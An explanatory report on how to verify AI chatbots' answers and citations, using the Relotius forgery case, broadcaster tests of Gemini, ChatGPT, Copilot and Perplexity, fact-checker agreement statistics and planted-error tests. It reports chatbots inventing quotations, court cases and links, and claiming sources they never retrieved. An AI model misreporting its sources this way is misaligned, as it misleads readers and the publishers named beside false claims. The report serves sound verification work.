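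Moreno, who was in the United States for another story, drove about 700 kilometres from Las Vegas to Arizona to find Tim Foley, another of the supposed militiamen. He showed Foley a photograph of Relotius, and Foley said he did not know him. A few days later Maloof said the same, and showed on camera that his hands lacked the tattoos Relotius had described.

Even then the editors hesitated, because Relotius showed them an email from Foley's wife that seemed to prove he had met Foley. He had altered her message, which originally asked how he could publish a long story about the militia without having been there. The magazine discovered the forgery when it opened his work email account. To show how easily Relotius could have faked such evidence, Moreno had a friend create an email address that differed by one digit from another supposed militiaman's and send the office an absurd message in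 the militiaman's name.

A checker can catch an honest mistake by comparing the article with the writer's material. A writer who misreads a date in a report will still hand over the report, and the checker can see that the dates differ. But a fabricator can invent both a statement and matching evidence, so to catch fabrication a checker needs evidence the writer does not control, such as Foley's own answer or the original email on the magazine's server.

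The two tasks overlap, because fabricators make ordinary mistakes too. When the department rechecked Relotius's articles, it found many factual errors that its checker had missed, and the commission thought these errors together might have raised suspicion. The department concluded that very careful checking could have uncovered the fabrications, but only if the checkers had doubted Relotius's word from the start.

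Other people at the magazine trusted the fact-checking department too much. In 2017 a crew from the company's television arm interviewed a boy from one of Relotius's stories and found that he had a different name and was in a different prison. Relotius explained away the discrepancies, and the crew did not pursue the matter, partly because they assumed the checkers had verified the story.

The commission proposed that writers always supply annotated manuscripts and be able to prove that they had visited the places they described. It also proposed a random deep check, in which an app would pick a page number each week and the checkers would ask the author of the story on that page for notes, photographs, recordings, and contact details of the people in it and of any interpreter or driver. If an issue has 100 pages of articles and a fabricator's stories run to four pages each, each story has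 a 4% chance of being checked. The chance that at least one of 40 such stories is checked is 1 − 0.96^40, or about 80%. People verifying AI outputs could similarly trace a few randomly chosen claims all the way to a primary source and give the rest a quicker check.

### Four faults in a citation

A link in a chatbot's answer may not be where the claim came from, even though it looks like a source note on an annotated draft. A language model can produce a statement from what it learned in training, and the system can attach a link afterwards. Gemini's answer about Elon Musk linked to a British newspaper's video, but its altered quotation was close to the wording in Radio France's own transcript, so Gemini must have got the words some other way.

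A chatbot's citations also depend on which pages it can reach. Stanford HAI attributes the differences in chatbots' citations to how their search systems are engineered and to legal considerations. Suzgun and colleagues add that companies that comply with publishers' policies may find BBC reports harder to retrieve than material with less legal protection. A weak citation may therefore mean that the system could not reach a better source.

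A citation can have any of four faults, and each calls for a different check.

| Fault | Example | What the verifier does |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | A court filing cites a case that no court decided | Looks for the source in a library, court database or web archive |
| The source does not say this | A quotation is missing from the linked article | Finds the passage and compares it with the claim |
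| The source is unreliable | A factual answer relies on a satirical column | Asks who publishes the source and how they know |
| The source repeats another | Five news sites carry the same agency report | Follows each one back and counts the original once |

Nonexistent sources have caused the most trouble in court. Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report in *GauntletScore*, a paper about their company's fact-checking system, that a public database kept by Damien Charlotin listed 2,292 cases of fabricated or suspect AI content in more than 40 countries by November 2026. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a US federal court sanctioned three lawyers after eight of the nine citations from their firm's AI tool turned out to be fictitious. In September 2026 the Tenth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, proposed requiring a person to verify the authorities, quotations and citations in any filing prepared with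 generative AI.

An invented court case is easy to expose because courts keep records of their decisions. A dead web link is harder to interpret because the page may once have existed. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all gave the Norwegian broadcaster NRK plausible links to pages that did not exist. According to the EBU, NRK worried that on polarising topics readers would think it had quietly removed an article. The publisher or a web archive can usually confirm whether a page ever existed.

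If the source exists, the verifier has to read it. When the BBC asked Perplexity why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, the answer included three quotations. Two did not appear in the cited articles or anywhere else. The third altered a union leader's words about pay cuts of up to £8,000, although the figure was right. The Finnish broadcaster Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for links that give an impression of research but don't support the text.

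Smaller distortions are harder to notice. Hobbs and Hinson's own company sent an AI-drafted message that credited a lawyer with an appeal court decision he had written about but never litigated. A checker who only confirmed that the lawyer's name and the case appeared together would have approved the message. Perplexity made a different kind of error when the Georgian broadcaster GPB asked it about Musk's salute. It found nothing about the salute on GPB's website and concluded that, according to the site, Musk had not made a Nazi salute.

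A source can support a claim exactly and still be a poor reason to believe it. When asked why Volodymyr Zelensky does not wear suits, ChatGPT and Copilot both cited a Czech site that the army's secret service had identified as spreading Russian disinformation. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) shows that chatbots were still citing such sources in July 2026. Gemini cited an eBay listing in an answer about Chinese exports.

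A source's reliability depends on the claim it is used to support. The Kremlin's website is a good source for what the Kremlin says. But when the Belgian broadcaster RTBF asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Gemini cited two Kremlin pages and one from a Russian embassy. Those pages did not mention the two constitutional changes that had let him stay in office.

Several respectable sources may carry no more weight than one if they all repeat the same report. ChatGPT told Radio-Canada that Justin Trudeau had called Donald Trump's tariffs a "stupid trade war". Trudeau had actually said, "It's a very stupid thing to do," but several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war. Radio-Canada's evaluator, whom the EBU quotes, thought the mistake probably came from those reports. A verifier who checked ChatGPT's claim against other news reports might have found plenty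 that made the same mistake.

Relotius made the same kind of error in a story that was mostly true. In 2015 he wrote about an Englishwoman, Kathryn Rawlins, who had used a First World War shell as a vase. He had exchanged emails with her and spoken briefly by phone, but he took many of the details from British newspapers, including the false claim that the shell was live. A reader found the errors with a Google search and wrote to the magazine, which never replied.

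Counting copies as confirmation makes a claim seem more likely than the evidence supports. Suppose a claim starts at even odds and a report of it is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. One report raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. Three independent reports raise them to 64 to 1 (4³), or over 98%. But if two of the three copied the other, the odds are still 4 to 1. GauntletScore also starts at even odds and counts evidence with a shared origin once, and it limits how far any one piece of evidence can move the result.

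AI models can do part of this tracing. In Santa Clara University's *Detecting Journalistic Sourcing at Scale*, they identified the type, name and title of the sources in news stories with 80–93% accuracy, but their best score for identifying why the journalist had included a source was only 56%. A model could draw up a list of people and documents to check, but a person would still have to judge which of them could actually establish the fact.

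In the Radio France answer, Gemini claimed that Musk was appealing to white supremacists and others, and named a Wikipedia page as its source without linking to it. The page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled article in *Le Monde*. The EBU calls this a dead end. A verifier with a subscription could go on to check *Le Monde*'s own sources, but most readers would have to stop at the paywall. Few would get even that far, since Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

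### How often citations fail

The broadcasters' 31% rate of significant sourcing issues is an average across products with very different rates. Gemini's rate was 72%, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the average would have been 18%.

The figure also combines claims that the cited source did not support, attributions that were wrong or impossible to verify, and answers with no sources. In 42% of its answers, Gemini gave no link to a specific page. In 54%, it claimed to draw on a source but gave no link to it or linked to something else. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of its answers. For example, Gemini told the Canadian broadcaster CBC that it was listing the causes of the Los Angeles fires "according to CBC News", but none of its five links led to CBC.

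The EBU suspects that Gemini responded to the request to use each broadcaster's reporting by naming the broadcaster without retrieving its articles. If so, the test overstates how often Gemini does this in ordinary use. Rates also ranged from 14% to 51% across broadcasters. The EBU warns against reading much into such differences, because each broadcaster rated only about 120 answers and some journalists may have been stricter than others.

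An earlier test looked only at whether AI search tools could identify a source. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in March 2025, describes how the Tow Center for Digital Journalism took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave an excerpt from each article to eight tools, for a total of 1,600 queries. Each tool had to name the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The task was easy, because the researchers chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among its first three results.

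The tools often gave wrong or speculative answers when they should have declined, and the paid versions gave more confidently incorrect answers than the free ones. Several tools made up links or cited copies of an article on other sites instead of the original. A licensing deal between the publisher and the AI company did not guarantee an accurate citation. The products have changed a great deal since then, so these results now mainly show what can go wrong.

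Hobbs and Hinson cite less direct evidence from 2026, a test by the AI company Vectara in which models summarise a document they are given. In October 2026 the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI added unsupported content in 6.5% to 19.2% of cases. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, did better than all four, at 5.6%. The test shows that models can depart from a source even when they are given it, but it doesn't measure how often a chatbot's links support its claims, because the chatbot also has to find the right page and attach it to the right sentence.

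NewsBench gives each answer a source-quality score from 0 to 100, based on the type of source, such as primary, scholarly, journalistic or informal, and on whether a state controls the outlet. Wilde and colleagues found that answers with better sources did not tend to make more accurate claims.

| Model | Average source-quality score | Answers with no false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.5 | 58.9% |
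| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8 | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.3 | 91.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 73.7 | 57.1% |

Four models are too few to establish a general pattern, but the result makes sense given what the score leaves out. It does not test whether the source supports the claim, ignores answers without sources, and does not yet penalize invented sources, though a penalty is planned. A model could therefore score well by citing excellent publications for claims they don't contain.

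*SourceBench* (2026) found that AI systems which cited more factual web pages also scored higher on a set of reasoning questions. This seems to contradict the NewsBench result, but NewsBench rated the type of source, while *SourceBench* rated the factuality of the pages. *SourceBench* also scored pages on how accountable their authors were, and that score was negatively correlated with correct answers. Both results suggest that a publisher's reputation is a poor substitute for reading the page.

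### What an AI company could hand over

Third parties now receive only the finished answer and its links. An AI company could give them something closer to an annotated draft:

- every search query the system sent, with the time
- the results that came back, including those it did not open
- the text of each page as the system retrieved it, since web pages change
- a link from each claim to the passage that supports it
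- a mark on each claim that has no such passage, as the equivalent of "on author"

If the company released these records only for the verifier's own test questions, it would not expose any user's conversations. In the Radio France case, the records would show whether Gemini had retrieved the broadcaster's transcript or the *Le Monde* article, and how the British newspaper's video ended up among its links. A verifier could also go straight to a passage instead of searching a long page for it.

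The records would still not show whether a source was right. If ChatGPT had opened three articles that misquoted Trudeau, a complete record would contain three passages supporting the false quotation, and the verifier would have to find a recording of what he said.

A link from a claim to a passage would not prove that the passage produced the claim, since the system could have written the sentence first and looked for support afterwards. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) proposes a test for AI-generated research that involves changing the evidence. An auditor alters one assumption or data item and runs the check again. If the check still passes when the item should matter, it never used the item. A company could similarly let verifiers remove a cited page and repeat the question several times. If the claim kept appearing, it probably did not depend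 on that page. For a reader who only wants to know whether the claim is true, where it came from matters less than whether the passage supports it, but its origin would matter to a publisher whose name appears beside it.

Eigner and colleagues also let the auditor see only the original claim, its source and the finished product, so that the reasoning of whoever built the product does not count as evidence for it. A chatbot's defence of its own answer deserves no more weight than Relotius's rebuttal of Moreno, so verifiers of AI answers could adopt the same rule by reading the passage and deciding what it supports before they look at the model's explanation.

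The records would also come from the company under examination, which could omit or alter entries, so verifiers would need some evidence of their own. Publishers have it in their server logs, which show when an AI company's software fetched a page. If the company reports that its system read a BBC article at 10:04, the BBC can check its logs for the visit. A missing visit would not prove the record false, because the system might have used a stored copy, but verifiers could then ask the company to produce that copy. Checking a few entries at random would make it risky for a company to falsify its records, just as the commission's weekly draw would have made it risky for Relotius to invent his stories.

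## Reaching a verdict, and how often checkers agree

Verifiers who have traced a claim to its source still have to decide how well the evidence supports it. Two careful people can read the same document and reach different verdicts because one tolerates more inaccuracy. Wilde and colleagues mention an AI's claim that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. A verdict on that claim could take any of four forms.

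| Form of verdict | Verdict on this claim | What readers can't tell from it |
|---|---|---|
| A magazine checker's correction | Change "all" to "some" | That the draft was ever wrong |
| A grade on a scale | Perhaps Half True | Which part is wrong |
| True or false | False, or true if the checker lets "all" pass as an approximation | How serious the error is |
| Supported by this source | Yes, if the source says "all" | Whether the source is right |

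### What each form leaves out

Magazine checkers propose a correction, or a hedge such as "according to police", and settle the wording with the author or editor. Readers see the improved sentence without learning that anyone doubted the original. Someone who checks a chatbot's answer after delivery can't fix it this way, but could record the smallest change that would make each false claim true. Readers can judge the size of an error better from a note such as "change 'all' to 'some'" than from a grade.

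PolitiFact began with six grades, which American Journalism Review lists as True, Mostly True, Half True, Barely True (now Mostly False), False and Pants on Fire. Markowitz and colleagues point out that a Pants on Fire claim is no more false than a False one. The lower grade means the claim is also ridiculous, so the scale mixes a finding about the evidence with an opinion of the claim. Rudy Giuliani, for example, received an early Pants on Fire for saying he was probably one of the four or five best-known Americans in the world. The *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker gave one Pinocchio for shading the facts and up to four for "whoppers". The *Post* dropped the column after its writer, Glenn Kessler, left in July 2025, according to *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026), a count of the world's fact-checking projects.

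FactCheck.org doesn't grade the claims it checks. *Blind Spots*, a doctoral dissertation (Amazeen, 2012), quotes the organization's Brooks Jackson explaining why. In 2008 Barack Obama's advertisements said that he had worked his way through college, when he had mainly relied on scholarships and family money. They also accused John McCain of planning to cut Medicare benefits, which McCain's spokesman had clearly denied. Jackson asked whether the Medicare falsehood was worth three of the college ones, or five, or ten, and saw no objective way to decide. A false-claim rate avoids the question by counting each falsehood once.

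True-or-false verdicts are the easiest to count, but they force checkers to label every doubtful claim true or false. NewsBench counts such claims as true, which keeps its false-claim rates low. "Supported by this source" is an easier verdict to reach, because the verifier only has to compare two texts. But ChatGPT's misquotation of Justin Trudeau would have passed that test, because several news reports contained the same mistake.

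### Measuring agreement beyond chance

Verifiers can test how far a verdict depends on who gives it by having two people check the same claims separately. The simplest measure is the share of claims on which they agree, but this can be high by chance. If both call nearly everything true, they will agree nearly all the time even if they never agree on which claims are false. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

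α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The observed disagreement is the share of claims on which the two verdicts differ. The expected disagreement is the chance that two verdicts drawn at random from both verifiers' pooled verdicts will differ. If the pool holds *n* verdicts, *F* of them "false" and *T* "true", that chance is 2*FT* / (*n*(*n* − 1)). Alpha is 1 when the verifiers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

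Suppose two verifiers check ten claims. They agree that four are false and four are true, and they disagree on the other two. Together they give 10 "false" and 10 "true" verdicts, so the expected disagreement is 2 × 10 × 10 / (20 × 19) = 0.526. The observed disagreement is 0.2, and alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.526 = 0.62. In the table, the number of disagreements stays the same while the number of claims that both call false decreases.

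| Both say false | Both say true | They differ | Raw agreement | Expected disagreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 80% | 0.526 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 80% | 0.337 | 0.41 |
| 0 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 0.189 | −0.06 |

In the last row the verifiers agree on 80% of the claims but never on a false one, so alpha falls slightly below zero.

AI answers produce the same effect because few of their claims are false. Suppose two verifiers each call 30 of 1,000 claims false, but only 15 claims are on both lists. They differ on 30 claims and agree on the other 97%, yet alpha is only 0.48. Social scientists usually look for an alpha of about 0.8. Some of the studies below use Cohen's kappa, a similar measure for two raters, or Fleiss' kappa, which allows for more than two.

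### What the agreement studies found

Amazeen compared FactCheck.org's and PolitiFact's verdicts on television advertisements from the 2008 presidential election. She counted any verdict short of fully true as finding an inaccuracy. The two outlets agreed on 39 of the 44 claims they had both checked, or 89%. The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* gives later counts that include the *Post*'s Fact Checker. Agreement ranged from 95% to 100%, depending on which outlets were compared, across 53 claims from 2008 and 97 from 2012.

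Of the 39 claims on which the fact-checkers in the dissertation agreed, they found an inaccuracy in 38 and rated only one true. With so few claims rated true, alpha is only about 0.25. In four of the five disagreements, PolitiFact gave a rating where FactCheck.org thought the wording or the evidence was unclear. Leaving out those four claims raises alpha to about 0.66. Because alpha changes so much when four claims are removed, it can't establish whether fact-checkers are reliable.

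The fifth disagreement was over an advertisement that contrasted Sarah Palin with Obama and said that she "took on oil producers". PolitiFact had rated the statement on its own, from a speech, as true. FactCheck.org called it misleading in the advertisement because Obama had tried to take on oil producers too. Verifiers who split AI answers into claims will have the same problem if some judge a claim alone and others judge it in context.

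Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, kept the grades separate and found less agreement. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) report in Appendix C of their own study that Lim collected 1,178 PolitiFact checks and 325 *Post* checks of statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential race. Two raters found 77 claims that both outlets had checked, which account for 154 of the 1,503 checks, or about one in ten.

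The outlets agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements in the Half True and Mostly False range. According to The Washington Stand, a conservative news site, they gave 49 of the 77 claims the same rating on a five-point scale, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.47. The kappa is 0.52 in the abstract of an earlier draft, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2017).

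That draft also said that 14 of 70 statements had received "two completely opposite ratings", and some headlines said that fact-checkers couldn't agree on what is true. Poynter (2017) checked the draft's tables and found no claim that one outlet had rated fully true and the other fully false. Lim had cut each scale in two, between Half True and Mostly False for PolitiFact and between two and three Pinocchios for the *Post*, so a claim that got neighbouring grades from the two outlets could be counted as having opposite ratings. Any verifier who converts grades into true or false will create some such conflicts.

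Markowitz and colleagues searched the *Post*'s list for 513 of Donald Trump's statements that PolitiFact had rated Half True or worse, and found 77.4% of them. The overlap is much larger than Lim's mainly because the *Post* meant its list to be complete. The matches make up just over 1% of the list's more than 30,000 entries.

The *Washington Post* and PolitiFact both graded 109 of the statements, and the correlation between their grades was 0.45. Most disagreements were by a single grade. The outlets agreed almost perfectly on statements PolitiFact rated Pants on Fire, but those it rated Half True received what looked like a random number of Pinocchios from the *Post*. Trump's claim to have won awards for environmental protection got four Pinocchios from the *Post* and Half True from PolitiFact, which took into account an award he had received for donating land.

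The researchers also report nearly complete agreement on whether statements were true or false. Of 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated True or Mostly True, a search for the exact wording found only one on the *Post*'s list. But the list contained no statements the *Post* considered true, so the test could not detect the opposite disagreement. A statement that PolitiFact considered false and the *Post* considered true would be missing, just like one the *Post* had never examined. About 35% of the Half True statements were missing, compared with about 20% of those with worse grades, so the *Post* may have found some of them acceptable. Better evidence comes from a random sample of 100 PolitiFact checks. Snopes had covered eight of the same statements and FactCheck.org 21, and neither disagreed with PolitiFact on whether any of them was true.

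Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, used software to match 749 of Snopes's 11,639 checks from 2016 to 2022 with checks by PolitiFact. Snopes and PolitiFact gave the same rating to 521 of the matched claims (69.6%). The researchers then read the other 228 pairs to find out why the ratings differed.

| Reason for the difference | Claims |
|---|---|
| Snopes used a finer label, such as Satire or Miscaptioned | 98 |
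| The outlets focused on different aspects of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
| Snopes could not yet decide and PolitiFact could | 13 |
| The verdicts conflicted | 1 |

The one conflict was over a claim that Ben Carson, a former Republican presidential candidate, had said illegal immigrants caught in voter fraud should be deported and lose their citizenship. Carson had written that this should happen to "anyone" caught in voter fraud. Snopes thought he had meant immigrants and rated the claim Mostly True, while PolitiFact thought "anyone" could include any American and rated it Mostly False.

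One conflict in 749 is the most favourable way to count. The researchers looked for explanations only among the pairs that disagreed, and some of the 521 agreeing pairs may also have been about different claims that happened to get the same rating. The 59 differences in focus are also real differences for a reader. For example, Snopes rated the claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay rise False, while PolitiFact rated it Mostly False because Congress had increased its office budgets. If we remove only the 57 mismatched pairs, the outlets gave the same rating to 521 of the remaining 692 claims, or 75%.

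Marietta, Barker and Bowser, in *Fact-Checking Polarized Politics* (2015), reached a much less favourable conclusion. They read what PolitiFact, FactCheck.org and the *Post*'s Fact Checker had published on three disputed subjects: whether the climate is changing, how much racism matters, and the consequences of the national debt. They found substantial differences in the questions the outlets asked and the answers they gave. According to Lee and colleagues' summary of the results, the outlets agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the debt, and only PolitiFact had examined racism. Marietta, Barker and Bowser compared the guidance a reader would get on a whole subject, and outlets can differ in that guidance without contradicting each other on any single claim.

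### Why the results differ

In all these studies, the fact-checkers had chosen what to check. In two experiments, professionals checked material that somebody else had chosen, and they agreed less. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), three fact-checkers researched 207 articles that Facebook's software had flagged for checking. All three gave the same verdict on 49.3% of the articles, and two of the three agreed on another 42.0%. Fleiss' kappa was 0.38. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023), professionals rated popular articles within about a day of publication, and kappa was 0.42.

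| Study | Who chose the material | How the verdicts were compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazeen | The fact-checkers | Any inaccuracy or none | 89% agreement |
| Lim | The fact-checkers | Five grades | 64% agreement |
| Lee and colleagues | The fact-checkers | Original ratings | 70% agreement |
| Allen and colleagues | Facebook's software | Four categories, including "can't tell" | 49% unanimous among three |

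Three people are less likely to all agree than two are. In Allen's experiment, an average pair agreed on about 63% of the articles (49.3% plus a third of 42.0%), almost the same as Lim's figure. Much of the difference between Amazeen's result and the others comes from merging the grades, since most disputes are about how false a statement is.

Agreement also depends on which claims are checked. Public fact-checkers usually drop claims they can't settle, and most of the claims they publish verdicts on are false. They also readily link to and cite each other's reporting, according to the American Press Institute, so two published verdicts may not be independent. A verifier who samples an AI answer and checks every claim in it can't drop the claims that are hard to settle, so their work is more like that of the hired professionals. They should expect agreement closer to a kappa or alpha of 0.4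 than to the near-unanimity found on campaign advertisements.

### Strictness in NewsBench

NewsBench supports this. Wilde and colleagues had several experts label the same items independently and used alpha to measure their agreement on each task. Alpha was 0.83 for the type of source and 0.72 for whether an answer was politically neutral, but only 0.39 for whether a claim was true. This may be surprising, since neutrality sounds more subjective than truth.

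The researchers selected the claims so that 20% were false. If the experts called about that share false, an alpha of 0.39 means that two experts agreed on roughly 80% of the claims, but that when one called a claim false, the other did so only about half the time.

The experts' recorded reasons showed that most of their disputes were about how strict to be. One claim was that "most states" openly say that the structure of the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. A strict expert would want statements from at least 97 of the UN's 193 members, while a more lenient one might accept evidence that such complaints are widespread. The written standard gives some support to both, because experts are supposed to judge whether the evidence supports the claim but use "false" only for clear contradictions. Evidence of widespread complaints neither establishes nor contradicts "most".

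The experts judged neutrality using a flowchart that sorted questions by type and applied named rules with examples. They could also make this judgment from the question and answer alone. Experts checking whether a claim is true have to look for evidence, and two of them may find different evidence.

### Remedies and what they cost

Clearer rules can help checkers agree. When Wilde and colleagues revised their guidelines on types of source, alpha rose from 0.74 to 0.82 on the same set of items. A similar rule for quantities might require a count to support "most". Such rules take rounds of trial and revision, and they will sometimes force a verdict that an experienced checker thinks is wrong. A stricter rule also raises every model's false-claim rate even when the answers stay the same, so verifiers need to publish their rules with their figures.

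Verifiers can also allow a "cannot tell" verdict. In the first experiment by Aslett and colleagues, this was the most common verdict on 16 of 155 articles. The option spares checkers from guessing but gives them another boundary to disagree about. The kappa of 0.42 was for ratings that included it. Unsettled claims also leave the error rate uncertain. If verifiers find 3 of 100 claims false and can't settle another 10, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 13%. Some of these verdicts soon go out of date. In April 2021 Snopes gave an Unproven rating to a claim that the rapper DMX had taken a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. PolitiFact rated the claim False three days later.

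Adjudication means settling a disagreement through discussion or a more senior verifier. In NewsBench at least two specialists labelled each test item, and a senior expert decided when they differed. Most of the extra work comes from the second opinion. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, two verifiers would carry out 2,000 checks, and the adjudicator would settle only 30 claims. The final label can make a disputed claim look certain, but verifiers can avoid this by publishing the original verdicts beside it.

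A majority vote requires more people but no senior expert. Aslett and colleagues paid each fact-checker $10 per article and usually used five, so one verdict cost about $50. Some verdicts still depended on a single vote. When the researchers kept only the false articles whose verdict would have stayed the same if one fact-checker had voted differently, two of their four main results on true-or-false ratings were no longer statistically significant.

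Publishing the reasons for a verdict lets readers settle some disputes for themselves. Readers of the two checks of Carson's remark can see that the verdicts depend on the word "anyone". Angie Holan, then PolitiFact's editor, told Poynter that ratings were "merely snapshots" meant to draw readers into the full article, but many readers may look only at the rating. Written reasons also take time and can't be added up into a score. A verifier checking an answer with 17 claims could save effort by explaining only the "false" verdicts and those on which checkers differed.

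### Agreement is not accuracy

Two verifiers who accept every claim will agree completely and miss every falsehood. Real verifiers can also agree on a mistake, either because they used the same faulty source or because they share political assumptions, as Uscinski argued in his objection to Amazeen. A second verdict adds little if the verifier has already read the first one. PolitiFact's check on DMX, for example, cited the one by Snopes.

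Checkers may also agree because none of them has the right evidence yet. In late 2012 PolitiFact rated as Half True Obama's assurance that people who liked their health insurance could keep it. IVN, a political commentary site, recounts that PolitiFact revised its view a year later and that the *Post* gave the claim four Pinocchios in October 2013. If another checker had also rated the claim Half True in 2012, PolitiFact's rating would have seemed more reliable but been no more accurate.

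Even carefully produced expert labels need checking. A senior fact-checker for NewsBench reviewed more than 200 claims that experts had marked true and the AI judge had marked false. The judge was right or had a reasonable objection in 60% of them. For example, the experts had marked as true the claim that all restrictions on Iran's missile programme had expired.

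## Measuring how often the verifier is wrong

Publications that employ checkers know far more about the errors they catch than about the ones they miss. In 2008 a student counted 1,153 changes that *Der Spiegel*'s checkers had made to a single issue, for a thesis that the trade publication Digiday traces to the University of Hamburg. According to Netzwerk Recherche's *Fact-Checking*, the record of a 2010 conference held at the magazine's offices, 559 of the changes corrected errors, 400 corrected imprecise statements, and others concerned spelling or style. More than 85% of the 959 corrections to errors and imprecise statements counted as relevant or very relevant. Editors rejected about one in eight of the checkers' proposed changes. Some of those were presumably false alarms, though an editor can also reject a good correction.

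These counts show that the department was useful, but not what share of the errors it caught. The 959 corrections might have removed nearly all of 1,000 errors or fewer than half of 2,000. A low count is just as hard to interpret. The man who checked Claas Relotius's stories made unusually few corrections, which could have meant that the manuscripts were clean.

Figures for missed errors usually include only those that somebody noticed. Peter Canby told the same conference that each issue of *The New Yorker* typically contained one or two small mistakes. Bertram Weiß, who helped plan the conference, listed among the open questions which errors checkers miss and which ones checking introduces.

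### Asking the people in the story

Since 1936 American researchers have estimated newspapers' error rates by sending stories to the people named in them. The largest of these surveys is by Scott Maier, a journalism professor at the University of Oregon. For a paper published in 2005 he sent 4,800 stories from 14 newspapers to their main sources and received 3,287 replies, according to a review of such studies by Jonathan Stray. The sources found at least one factual error in 48% of the stories. The share rose to 61% when subjective errors, such as a missing fact or a misleading emphasis, were included. Neue Zürcher Zeitung's *More errors in US newspapers* (2006) counted both kinds of error as factual and reported that 61% of the stories contained "factual inaccuracies".

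Maier described a survey of 22 newspapers at the 2010 conference. Misquotations were the most common factual error, at about a fifth of the total, and wrong headlines and numbers were also frequent. Most of the errors were fairly small; the sources rated them 2.8 on average, on a scale from 1 (minor) to 7 (major).

The method works well for facts that the source knows firsthand, such as their own job title or what they said to the reporter. A letter to Tim Foley, whom Relotius had never met, would have exposed that story at once. But sources can't correct what they don't know, and they may have supplied the error themselves, though only about one in a hundred of those who reported errors admitted this. A survey also can't reach a person the writer invented.

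About a third of Maier's sources didn't reply, and those with a complaint may have been more likely to answer. The share of stories with a factual error would fall from 48% to 33% if none of the missing sources had reported one, and rise to 64% if all of them had.

The survey also counts an error whenever a source alleges one. Slate notes that a later study by Maier, which counted 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories, assumed that the sources were right. Tillinghast (1982), in *Newspaper Errors*, tested that assumption by showing sources' complaints to the reporters. Sources had returned 270 articles from two newspapers in San Jose, California, and alleged 200 errors, not counting those in headlines. The reporters disputed 78% of these, accepting 46% of the alleged factual errors but only 5% of the alleged subjective ones.

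Tillinghast counted misquotations as subjective errors because the complaints were mostly matters of judgment. Maier counted them as factual, so his largest category of factual error is one that the San Jose reporters nearly always disputed. But those reporters were judging their own work, and Tillinghast suspected that errors were more common than they would or could admit. Reporters over 35 accepted 40% of the complaints, compared with 14% among younger reporters.

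When Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl repeated the survey abroad, sources found factual errors in 60% of Swiss stories and 52% of Italian ones, though only 15% of the Italian sources replied. Maier warned against ranking the three countries by error rate, since European sources might be stricter.

The broadcasters who rated AI answers for the EBU were in much the same position as Maier's sources. They could spot an altered quotation from their own programmes, but if their original report was wrong, they might mark a faithful summary of it as accurate.

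### Planting errors

Measuring a verifier's errors requires testing it on claims already known to be true or false, whereas a survey of sources measures the errors in a published text. The test gives the verifier's sensitivity, which is the share of false claims it flags as false, and its specificity, which is the share of true claims it accepts as true. Neither rate is very informative alone, because a verifier that flags every claim as false has perfect sensitivity but zero specificity.

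The most direct way to measure sensitivity is to plant errors. A colleague takes an AI answer whose claims have all been confirmed, changes one detail, and slips the answer in among the ordinary ones. If the verifier flags 45 of 60 planted errors, its sensitivity is 75%, with a margin of error of about 11 points. Narrowing the margin to five points would take about 290 planted errors. A magazine that tried this would risk printing a planted error. Third parties that check chatbots can do it safely because they publish their verdicts and not the answers, but they need to leave the planted errors out of the chatbot's results.

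Lavinda (2026) tested an AI verifier this way in *Known Good, Known Bad*. A chemist at Yeshiva University, she wrote up an organic chemistry experiment with data she had verified, then made five more versions, each with a planted fault. In July 2026 she gave each of the six write-ups to the free version of ChatGPT in a separate conversation. She first asked for an ordinary evaluation, then said that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong with the results, and finally asked for a line-by-line audit.

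ChatGPT found three of the five faults at the first request and the other two after the remark about the teaching assistant. The requests always came in the same order, so the improvement may have come from the hint or simply from looking a second time. A verifier that has been alerted to a test may still perform better than usual, so people who plant errors should not reveal when they do it.

One of the faults that ChatGPT missed at first was about the scale of the experiment. It eventually noticed the problem with the units but kept a conclusion that followed from the wrong scale. Lavinda scores flagging a fault separately from repairing it correctly.

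With only five faults, catching three is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from 15% to 95%. The test provides even less evidence about specificity because it included only one correct version. ChatGPT got the calculation right for that version but raised speculative concerns about it, and Lavinda notes that an estimate would require several verified cases. Some of her altered versions changed more than one thing, so it isn't always clear what ChatGPT reacted to. She presents the study as a demonstration of the method.

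Larger tests are feasible. In one that Lavinda cites, Omar and colleagues inserted a single invented detail into doctor-validated descriptions of patients. Six AI models produced 5,400 outputs, and under ordinary conditions they repeated or elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 83% of outputs.

Planted errors are limited to the kinds the planter thinks of. Someone who alters dates and names will learn how well the verifier catches those errors. It is much harder to imitate an error like the one Gemini made when it treated remarks from a satirical radio programme as fact.

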